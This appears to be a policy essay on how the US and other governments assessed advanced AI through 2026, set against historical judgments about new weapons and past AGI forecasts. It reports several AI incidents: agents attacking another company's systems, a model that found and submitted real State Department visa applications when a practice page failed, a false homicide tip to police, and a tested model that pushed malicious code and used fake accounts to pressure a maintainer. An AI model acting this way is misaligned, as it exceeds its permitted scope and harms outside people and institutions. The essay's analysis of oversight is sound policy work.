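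Trump's order gives the government early access to some advanced models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that this access can begin up to 30 days before a developer releases a model to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. Trump planned to sign the stricter draft in late May but held off after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to PPC Land.

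### Who would test the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, was the obvious body to use those 30 days, but it was in poor shape. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned without a public explanation in July after three months, as Collins reported in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026). In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while the government put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reviews had stopped.

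By early September the White House had finished a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes a struggle for influence between the Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre and controls chip exports, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. One source dismissed the latter as a shop of "thinkers" without legal powers. A White House spokesperson called the account of a struggle "fake news". Officials were still debating whether to create an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry body that polices American stockbrokers. Sacks opposed it. Meanwhile, the United States was urging other G20 countries not to set up new AI regulators.

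Most of this reporting relies on anonymous sources, and people who lose an argument inside a government have reasons to talk to journalists. But nobody described in it seems to have doubted that the models were powerful. The dispute was over who should check them and whether any rules should follow.

### What Trump called a hoax

In July a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He pointed to the attack and to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks and asked the government to help with international coordination.

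Trump replied in social media posts on 14 September, calling the idea of "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) also quotes his claim that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

These posts denied that AI was dangerous but not that it was powerful. Three weeks later Trump wrote that many people considered AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes him as an enthusiast for faster AI development from the start, who now sees the AI boom as his own achievement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia held stronger forms of both views. In the month he declared that AGI had arrived, he also agreed with Trump, who had phoned him during a live interview, that there was too much alarm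 about AI.

Other people in the administration worried about AI without expecting machines to take over. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), summarising a New York Times report, describes a private debate about whether AI could destabilise the economy, which an official can fear without believing in AGI.

The two beliefs support different policies. An official who thinks AI is very powerful but not very dangerous has reason to speed up development at home and keep the best chips from rivals, which fairly describes American policy for most of the year. An official who thinks AI is unreliable has reason to require accident reports, even if AGI is a century away. So a government can reject warnings of extinction and still have judged the technology's power correctly. A ministry might also make the opposite mistake by preparing carefully for accidents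 with today's models without ever considering what much stronger ones would do.

Trump's best argument was about motives, when he asked whether the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. Amodei and Altman might gain from rules that cost smaller competitors more, and Basu reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts linked the alarm to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. But Huang had at least as strong an interest on the other side, because a slowdown would hurt his chip sales. These motives are a reason to check all their claims, but by then the government's testing centre no longer published anything that would help outsiders do so.

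Amodei's warning included a timeframe, so it can be checked in September 2027 if people can agree on what would count as taking over the internet.

### From the accord to the task force

On the morning of 29 September, it was not clear that either a presidential task force on AI or an AI "czar" was a priority (Gold, 2026, *Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*). Later that day Trump announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had signed a voluntary accord. It covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a way to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

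The executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but did not change the legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. As a result, the term "super intelligence" in an American government document no longer shows that the writer expects machines to surpass people.

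On 4 October Trump announced a task force after all, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that it has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and determine the federal government's responsibilities. If the 120 days run from the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027.

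The task force had its first emergency within days. During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a visa application. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The model submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August, and the department processed none of them. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

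On 9 October the task force's leaders said that AI companies had to disclose such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the administration's approach had until then been nominally voluntary and that the statement mentioned no penalties. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design a reporting process. It also set up a risk study and several committees, according to Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

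Trump's officials went from "hoax" to "not optional" in less than four weeks. The misuse of a government website probably did most to change their tone, because it gave the administration a grievance of its own. Politics may also have played a part, because AI had become a liability for Republicans weeks before the midterm elections. Neither explanation requires Trump to have changed his mind about extinction. The October measures dealt with models submitting forms and tips they shouldn't, a danger nobody in the administration still disputed.

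### November and December

On 6 November, Trump moved his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to another role, and Stephen Miller replaced her (Phillips 2026, *Susie Wiles, first female White House chief of staff, to leave role*). The task force had reported to Trump and Wiles. She had coordinated all the departments involved in American AI policy for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*.

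Trump's own statements that month seem to conflict. Early in November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The statements are consistent if "guardrails" means promises made by companies and "regulation" means rules enforceable by law.

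The new deadlines followed that distinction. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published what they had agreed:

- By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

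Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the labs' pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no set date to finish. The task force's report is due a day after the January deadline, so unless the auditors work very fast, Clayton will have to say what the government is responsible for before he sees their findings.

Public evidence of AI's capabilities grew quickly over the same months, so doubts about them were much harder to justify in December than in June. By the time of the hoax posts, people had seen OpenAI's agents attack another company, and an engineer had used an AI coding agent to set a record for factoring the large numbers that protect some encrypted messages, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026). Two days after Trump announced the task force, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased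 model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, as Retraction Watch reported in October. On 26 October OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science, which The New York Times covered in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November. Four days after Trump's remark about robust regulation, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P versus NP and open since the late 1970s, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). AI's performance on ordinary work was more uneven. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research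 tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

### What each channel can see

Governments now learn about advanced AI through several routes, and companies control most of them to some degree.

| Channel | What it can see | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models it tests itself, sometimes with safeguards off | It depends on companies for access |
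| CAISSI in the United States | Some models before release | A budget of $10 million a year, no permanent head, no public reports |
| Company briefings | Potentially everything the company knows | The company decides what to tell, and when |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Internal models and records, within an agreed scope | They don't work for governments, and companies can redact their reports |
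| Staff who resign in public | What they worked on | They may owe the company confidentiality, and their knowledge soon dates |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) showed in July what a government can learn by running its own tests. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so the test put outsiders at risk, though the institute says no harm resulted. Its staff then replayed the scenario with changes. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. If a company had run the same experiment, ministers would have had to rely on its account of the result.

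The American centre has about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials have also begun reporting informally to a White House office. A related plan to move three of its leaders to the White House was officially meant to bring them closer to decision-makers after coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

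Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Both outcomes are plausible. More direct access to the president helps if the findings are sound and he wants to hear them. Ending public reports is harder to defend, because Congress and outside researchers can no longer check the centre's work. Trump has also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI's risks, which might give him a second opinion.

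Even at their best, company briefings can reach a government late, as the visa applications show. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, five months after the first application. Governments can learn about many such episodes only from company briefings, because an agency that receives a badly completed form has no obvious reason to suspect that an AI model was involved.

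Since October some outsiders have worked inside the laboratories. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees', and said it could require narrow redactions in their reports but not veto them (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which will publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These evaluators probably have the best view of unreleased models of anyone outside the companies. Officials will have to rely on the published reports or ask the companies for more.

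Staff who resign publicly say things that no briefing would include, but usually in general terms. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. An official can't do much with a judgment like "broken" except ask the company more pointed questions. On 8 October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories. If many did, governments would hear more warnings at first, but fewer insiders would be left to give later ones.

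### Models that nobody outside can use

Laboratories now have internal models stronger than those they sell. Examples are Mythos in June and the model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts in October. Anthropic said an internal Claude model found the core of the company's own refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI published its result (*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, 2026).

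An official who tries the public products is therefore judging technology that is out of date by an unknown number of months. The June order only partly closes this gap. According to BGR, the 30 days come before a release to other trusted partners, so they apparently would not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. That matters most if AI's main effect is to speed up AI research, the ability Amodei cited when he asked for a slower pace, because a company could get much of that benefit without releasing anything.

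Companies are also selective about what they keep secret. They have good reason to publicise a model that proves theorems, so governments hear of such abilities quickly. Governments hear about failures when a company investigates and decides to report them. These reports became more common in the autumn, but the delay in the visa case was long. Official estimates of AI's danger are therefore likely to be more out of date than official estimates of its power.

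### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's most distinctive contribution in 2026 was testing, from which a government can learn a great deal without committing to much. The institute published awkward findings about a model from a company it depends on for access, which is some evidence of its independence.

The European Union's decision to postpone parts of its AI Act is weak evidence about whether European governments expect AGI. An amendment in force since 27 July delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties mostly concern particular uses, such as screening job applicants, and the Act deals with general-purpose models separately. The delay shows that European governments took business complaints seriously, but it does not necessarily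 conflict with von der Leyen's forecast that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026.

On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model abroad but not access to it through a website or app. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Technology already published is exempt, including the open models for which Chinese companies are best known. Still, governments rarely restrict exports of technology they consider hype. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with even Xi Jinping's attitude.

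Washington was also stricter about hardware than about models. On 19 November, the day Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation, the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule closed a gap that had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia's chips without importing them. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that one of those laboratories, Moonshot, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely.

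## What the historical record predicts for AGI

By December 2026 the American government was restricting the chips that Chinese laboratories could use, while safety measures at American companies remained voluntary. Nobody knows yet whether this was a misjudgment. Governments' judgments about new weapons between 1930 and 1961 suggest where officials tend to go wrong, and lead to five predictions about AGI. Each prediction needs an observation that would count against it, because one can find a wartime precedent for almost anything.

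| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Governments commit late, after a demonstration | A major government spends at least 0.1 per cent of national output a year on its own AGI project before any event that its leaders cite as proof |
| A few individuals carry the message | A government changes course mainly because of a routine report from its own testing agency |
| Officials misjudge cost and time more than possibility | Spending keeps rising into the mid-2030s, but AI still cannot do whole kinds of intellectual work, for reasons that more money and time would not fix |
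| Governments overestimate rivals when afraid and underestimate them when confident | China turns out to have had a bigger AGI programme than the Americans who feared one supposed |
| Commitment, once made, grows fast | A government starts a national AGI project, and three years later its budget has not even tripled |

The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary. The American bomb project took 0.4 per cent of national output at its peak, so 0.1 per cent, or about $30 billion a year for the United States today, is a low threshold for a serious national effort.

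### Waiting for proof

Stalin is the clearest case of a leader who waited. His agents had the British findings on the atomic bomb in 1941, but he built an atomic industry only after Hiroshima. Britain's Air Ministry did not accept that Whittle's jet engine was practical until two years after it first ran, and Hitler gave the V-2 top priority after watching a film of a successful flight.

The decisions to build the atomic bomb are a serious counterexample. Churchill and Roosevelt backed the work in 1941, more than a year before anyone produced a chain reaction and nearly four years before the first test. They acted on calculations and on fear of Germany. Leaders can apparently act without a demonstration if they trust a scientist's estimate and are frightened enough of a rival.

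Governments have been quick to take easy steps on AI but have taken hardly any difficult ones. Britain had a testing institute a year after ChatGPT appeared. The White House ordered companies to disclose incidents only after a model had misused a government website. The American chip controls of October 2022 are an exception, since officials imposed them before ChatGPT appeared, out of concern about China.

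By December 2026 AI had supplied many demonstrations, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, yet no government had publicly started an AGI project anywhere near the threshold. Perhaps leaders respond only to demonstrations that cause harm. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Klyman and Piliero point out that the rules on nuclear weapons followed the destruction of two cities, and that AI has not caused mass deaths. But American officials may also see no need for a government project, because several companies are already trying to build AGI, whereas no company would have built the bomb plants on its own in 1942. A government can therefore believe AGI is feasible and still spend very little on it.

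### Who carries the message

Oliphant and Lawrence pushed the American bomb project forward, and Rowe and Tizard did the same for British radar. But Stalin needed no such individual to persuade him in August 1945. The prediction is also hard to refute, because historians can find an influential individual behind almost any decision. The test in the table is therefore whether a change of course came from routine work.

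The people with the most alarming messages about AI were not especially persuasive in the White House in 2026. Trump dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have affected the White House less than the public. Individuals did matter, but those with access to Trump, such as Sacks and Huang, mostly reassured him. Their influence is closer to Lindemann's through his friendship with Churchill than to Oliphant's through his journey to Berkeley.

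### Cost, time and possibility

The MAUD committee correctly judged that a bomb would work but underestimated the cost of the plant by a factor of more than forty. Groves never doubted that the Soviet Union could eventually build a bomb, but he expected it to take over a decade longer than it did. The American turbine committee, the British rocket specialists and Lighthill were exceptions, who misjudged what was possible because they pictured the wrong design.

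Officials now argue mainly about dates, as the 2026 survey of American national security practitioners suggests.

The most specific forecasters show how large the errors can be. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario for how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Their own review, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that progress on the measures they had quantified ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, they had expected the best model to solve 85 per cent of a set of software repair tasks by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5 per cent. They came closer on OpenAI's annualised revenue, which they expected to reach $18 billion and which reached about $20 billion. These errors are small beside the MAUD committee's, though the predictions cover less than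 a year.

Their expected dates moved much more. *AI 2027 Update* (2026), by FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had contributed to the scenario, tracks the predicted arrival of AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading laboratory, but faster and more cheaply. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to late 2029 and his colleague Eli Lifland's to early 2032. In April both moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. FutureSearch moved its own forecast from 2032 to 2031. A ministry that had planned around either man's forecast would have had to revise its plans twice in a year.

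### Fear and confidence

Americans feared Germany and overestimated its bomb project, and after Sputnik they overestimated Soviet missiles. In between, they were confident of their monopoly and underestimated the Soviet bomb. The Japanese navy is an exception to this pattern. It had good reason to fear the United States in 1943, but its committee still underestimated the Americans. Fear may lead to overestimates only when officials can do something about the threat, and the Japanese navy couldn't do much.

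American officials seem to have made both errors about China within three months. In November 2024, the US-China commission called for a crash programme and probably exaggerated what China's leaders wanted. The officials whom DeepSeek surprised in January 2025 had underestimated what Chinese engineers could do.

The gap between Chinese and American AI models has stayed narrow. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) estimates that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the leading American ones in mid-2026. The scorecard is one forum writer's grading of an earlier forecast, and an AI model did much of the research. By comparison, Ord lists a Soviet lag of four years for the fission bomb and one to three years for the fusion bomb, depending on which Soviet test counts.

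There is less sign of a Chinese national project. In April 2026, FutureSearch remarked on how little had been visible from China over the previous year. In May, the Chinese and American leaders agreed in Beijing to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Neither rules out a secret programme, and Soviet secrecy in the 1940s also looked like inactivity.

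### What happens after the decision

American spending on the bomb rose more than a hundredfold after the government decided to build it. The Soviet project grew from a small laboratory into an industry after Hiroshima. War or its immediate aftermath drove both programmes. The American Strategic Computing Initiative, driven only by fear of Japan's computer industry, lost much of its AI funding after four years. Governments seem to lose interest more easily when the pressure is only commercial.

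Nobody can test this prediction for AGI yet, because no government has made such a commitment and the growth in spending has come from companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta alone spent the equivalent of about 1 per cent of American output in 2025, more than twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. If the US government decided to build AGI itself, it would join an effort that is already larger than the Manhattan Project, so total spending could not grow a hundredfold again, although the government's own share could.

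### Where the comparison with the bomb fails

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. A few are detailed histories of particular treaties or periods, some compare several technologies, and others use the bomb mainly to introduce a proposal. Hatz describes these uses but does not assess how well each work argues its case. Her main finding is that the comparison can be useful even though the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows what is unlikely to work, and makes ambitious ideas such as international control respectable enough to discuss. She also reports concerns raised in the works themselves, including that there is only one nuclear history to learn from and that the surviving record may be biased.

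This defence is enough for warnings and ideas, but not for forecasts. A past case can provide a warning even if it differs from AGI in most ways. A forecast that officials will repeat an error depends on the causes of that error still being present, so it has to account for how each difference changes the odds of repeating it.

**Companies hold the knowledge needed to judge AI.** Klyman and Piliero note that firms built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two. When officials assess AI, they have to rely on people with a financial interest in the answer. This makes misjudgment more likely, especially about AI's dangers.

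**The public uses the technology.** Any minister can open a chatbot, whereas General Arnold had to cross the Atlantic to see a jet engine, so outright disbelief is less likely. But this access only partly protects against disbelief, because the strongest models are available only inside the laboratories.

**Capability grows by degrees.** No single test will settle whether AGI exists, which makes officials more likely to misjudge when to act. Even the atomic bomb was a leap only on some measures. According to Ord, plutonium is about three million times as explosive as the same weight of TNT, but another bomb of the Nagasaki type probably still cost more than TNT with the same explosive power. Gradual growth does give forecasters frequent feedback. American analysts forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better once they could compare their predictions with events, and AI forecasters get new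 results every few weeks. This should reduce their errors, unless AI speeds up its own development. If a system made AI research ten times faster, an official whose information was six months old would be missing about five years of progress at the earlier pace.

**AGI has many possible uses.** Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, whereas a civilian reactor can run without the processes that produce bomb material. Each ministry is therefore likely to judge AI by the use it knows best. The British government has stressed growth, and the Chinese government adoption. Officials may well see that AI is important but misjudge which of its uses are important.

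Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that AGI would be an information technology, like the internet or radio, and would affect a war only after someone connected it to weapons or infrastructure. She notes that people also compared earlier information technologies with nuclear weapons, and that scholars found the comparisons misleading. She expects governments to manage AGI with norms and loose cooperation, because they have never done much more than that about cyberattacks and have no agreement on automation. Her argument is strongest for early uses of AGI and weaker if AI can design weapons or run large cyberattacks by itself, because connecting it to other systems would then take much less time.

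**Software is easy to copy.** A company cannot take back a model it has released openly, but foreign officials can download and test it, which the CIA could never do with a Soviet reactor. This makes states less likely to misjudge a rival, at least on the models the rival chooses to release.

The world is also not in a general war. The German army could dismiss the bomb in 1942 because it would come too late to affect the war, but nobody has a comparable deadline for AGI. Officials therefore have less excuse for ignoring AGI, though they also have less reason to hurry.

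### Forecasts of governments waking up

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of what governments will do. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that Washington would ignore AGI for too long and then move all at once. He expected the mood there to become "somber" around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The project would not have to be a nationalised laboratory. He imagined something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, in which the leading laboratories would agree more or less voluntarily to merge and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

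His first precedent was March 2020, when American officials went from dismissing Covid to shutting down the country, and Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of national output. His second was the atomic bomb. He wrote that the government acted once a majority of scientists had come to believe in it, but Roosevelt told Bush to move fast before the National Academy had delivered its favourable review. So a president might commit to AGI well before scientists agree, if someone they trust brings them a frightening estimate. The Covid precedent suggests instead that governments move when people are visibly dying.

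Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined a similar awakening in *AI 2027*. In the summer of 2027, the White House grasps what is happening. A leak alarms the public that autumn, and the government begins to share control of the leading company. In the scenario, China's leader has already committed fully to the race in mid-2026 and started to nationalise AI research.

Some of these claims have come due:

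| Forecast | Due | The position in early December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington becomes "somber" about AGI (*Situational Awareness*) | 2026–27 | Trump called AI takeover a hoax in September and set up a task force in October | Partly right, with a year to run |
| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading laboratory (*AI 2027*) | 2026 | It signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025 and fell out with the company in February 2026 | Right about contracts, wrong about a smooth relationship |
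| China begins to nationalise AI research (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | No public sign | Wrong, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Open-source AI fades, leaving America a lasting lead (*Situational Awareness*) | No fixed date | Chinese open models are some months behind | Wrong so far |
| A government AGI project (*Situational Awareness*) | 2027–28 | None | Not due |

FutureSearch is more impressed by *AI 2027* than this table suggests. After Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal judge blocked the label. OpenAI accepted the terms and expanded its own contract. FutureSearch likens this episode to a passage in which the government pushes "AI safety sympathizers" out of the leading laboratory in 2027. There is some resemblance, but it is loose, because the scenario concerned individual employees and the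 actual dispute was over a contract. Readers who look for matches in a long, detailed story will find some. *AI 2027* did correctly predict that a leading company would keep its best model from the public, though this happened months earlier than the scenario had it.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* called the open-source claim the clearest failure and left open whether AGI would arrive by 2027, because nobody had shown AI doing research from start to finish. That reason weakened in October, when an internal Claude model found the core of a major result in computer science with no human input.

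### A workshop on the government's role

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a more careful attempt to put numbers on such forecasts. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, held a three-hour online workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The participants considered how likely the US government was to build and acquire the first system that would make AI research ten times faster, assuming that this system appeared in the United States by the end of 2035.

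The definition required the government to decide when training started and stopped, and to obtain the finished model to use as it wished. Regulating a company or buying its model afterwards did not count.

Each participant first made a private estimate and gave reasons. They then saw one another's answers under pseudonyms, studied data on 35 earlier American innovations, discussed them and estimated again. The organisers averaged the final answers instead of asking for a consensus. The average was 34 per cent overall, 28 per cent among the forecasters and 40 per cent among the policy experts. The participants' 90 per cent intervals were wide, running on average from 11 to 61 per cent.

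| How the government might build it | Probability |
|---|---|
| By leading a consortium of laboratories | 14% |
| Through a contract with one company | 9% |
| In a government laboratory | 4% |
| By nationalising a company partway through | 4% |
| By legally compelling a company | 3% |

The historical data suggested a higher figure. The government had led 78 per cent of the very expensive projects in the data, 63 per cent of the ambitious scientific ones, 57 per cent of those with both civilian and military uses and 40 per cent of the general-purpose technologies, but only 23 per cent of past advances in AI. Weighting these groups equally gave 59 per cent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, most of them only slightly. They were probably right not to adopt the historical figure outright, because such lists contain technologies that succeeded, and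 because companies already lead in AI.

Several of the participants' reasons concern what officials will notice. Four thought the system might arrive within a few years, before a slow government had made a plan. Three thought the government was more likely to acquire one after someone else had built it. One doubted that faster AI research would catch officials' attention the way a more dramatic ability would. But three said the government would step in if China seemed about to catch up. These arguments fit the wartime pattern, in which governments committed late unless they feared a rival.

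Nobody can check the 34 per cent estimate against the outcome until such a system exists, and it comes from only eleven people. Discussion hardly changed their minds, since their first estimates predicted their final ones very closely. Forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", a similar question, at only 13 per cent.

Forcing a company to build AGI is one of the less likely paths, but officials have already considered a much milder form of compulsion. According to FutureSearch, the Pentagon threatened in early 2026 to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic remove safeguards from its models.

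### Imagined races

Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND analyst, came to see the missile gap as the same mistake as the fear of a German bomb. In both cases, able and well-meaning people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy that had in fact decided not to race. The main effect was that dangerous weapons were built sooner. People who fear an unsafe Chinese AGI could repeat the error by calling for an American sprint. They could avoid it by first insisting on good evidence that a rival is sprinting, such as researchers who stop publishing, unexplained use of computing power or a jump in government spending. It would also help to be suspicious when the evidence for a race is too secret for outsiders to check.

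But scepticism about a rival can be fatal. If Germany had been building a bomb, an Allied government that waited for proof might have lost the war. If the American project had begun only when the Strasbourg papers arrived, and had moved at its actual pace, it would have produced a bomb in the spring of 1948. Nobody in 1941 could have provided near-certainty in time.

The American decision to start the Manhattan Project was reasonable, even though it rested on a false belief. The lack of change after the Strasbourg papers, or after satellite photographs disproved the missile gap, is much harder to defend. A government that starts an AGI project out of fear should decide beforehand what evidence about its rival would make it slow down. Simple checks are also very useful, as Peierls showed with his lecture lists, and large data centres are harder to hide than a few physicists.

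The comparison also leaves out a risk specific to AI. Racing to build AGI might leave too little time to make it safe, whereas racing to build an atomic bomb did not make the bomb more likely to escape its makers' control. For someone who takes that danger seriously, racing against an imagined rival would do far more harm than wasting money. Aschenbrenner takes it seriously too, but he thinks that only a government with a clear lead could risk slowing down. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he is too pessimistic about international cooperation, and that describing AGI as a matter of national security is dangerous. If officials adopt that description and rivals respond in kind, they could start a real race.

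### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think AI should be compared to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, rather than to decisive technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around them, which is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They would rather make society resilient than try to limit who can have powerful AI. If they are right, governments are more likely to overestimate AI than to underestimate it, as Hitler did with the V-2 and Japan's planners did with the Fifth Generation computers.

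Some evidence points to slow adoption. The AI Futures Project concedes that the AI assistants of 2025 struggled to find wide use. Aschenbrenner expected AI to bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue by about 2026, and in the spring the scorecard rated that target as well out of reach. Revenue has been catching up, however. OpenAI's annualised revenue alone was about $50 billion at the end of November, though it had hardly grown in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Most people who forecast AI companies' revenues for 2025 guessed too low, by about a factor of two.

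Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is mainly about how fast the rest of the economy can absorb new abilities, so rapid progress in mathematics and programming does not refute it. Their claim is least convincing for AI research itself, because the laboratories that build the models can use them at once, without waiting for hospitals, courts or schools to reorganise. Officials could easily overestimate how soon AI will change hospitals while underestimating how soon it will change the laboratories that make it.
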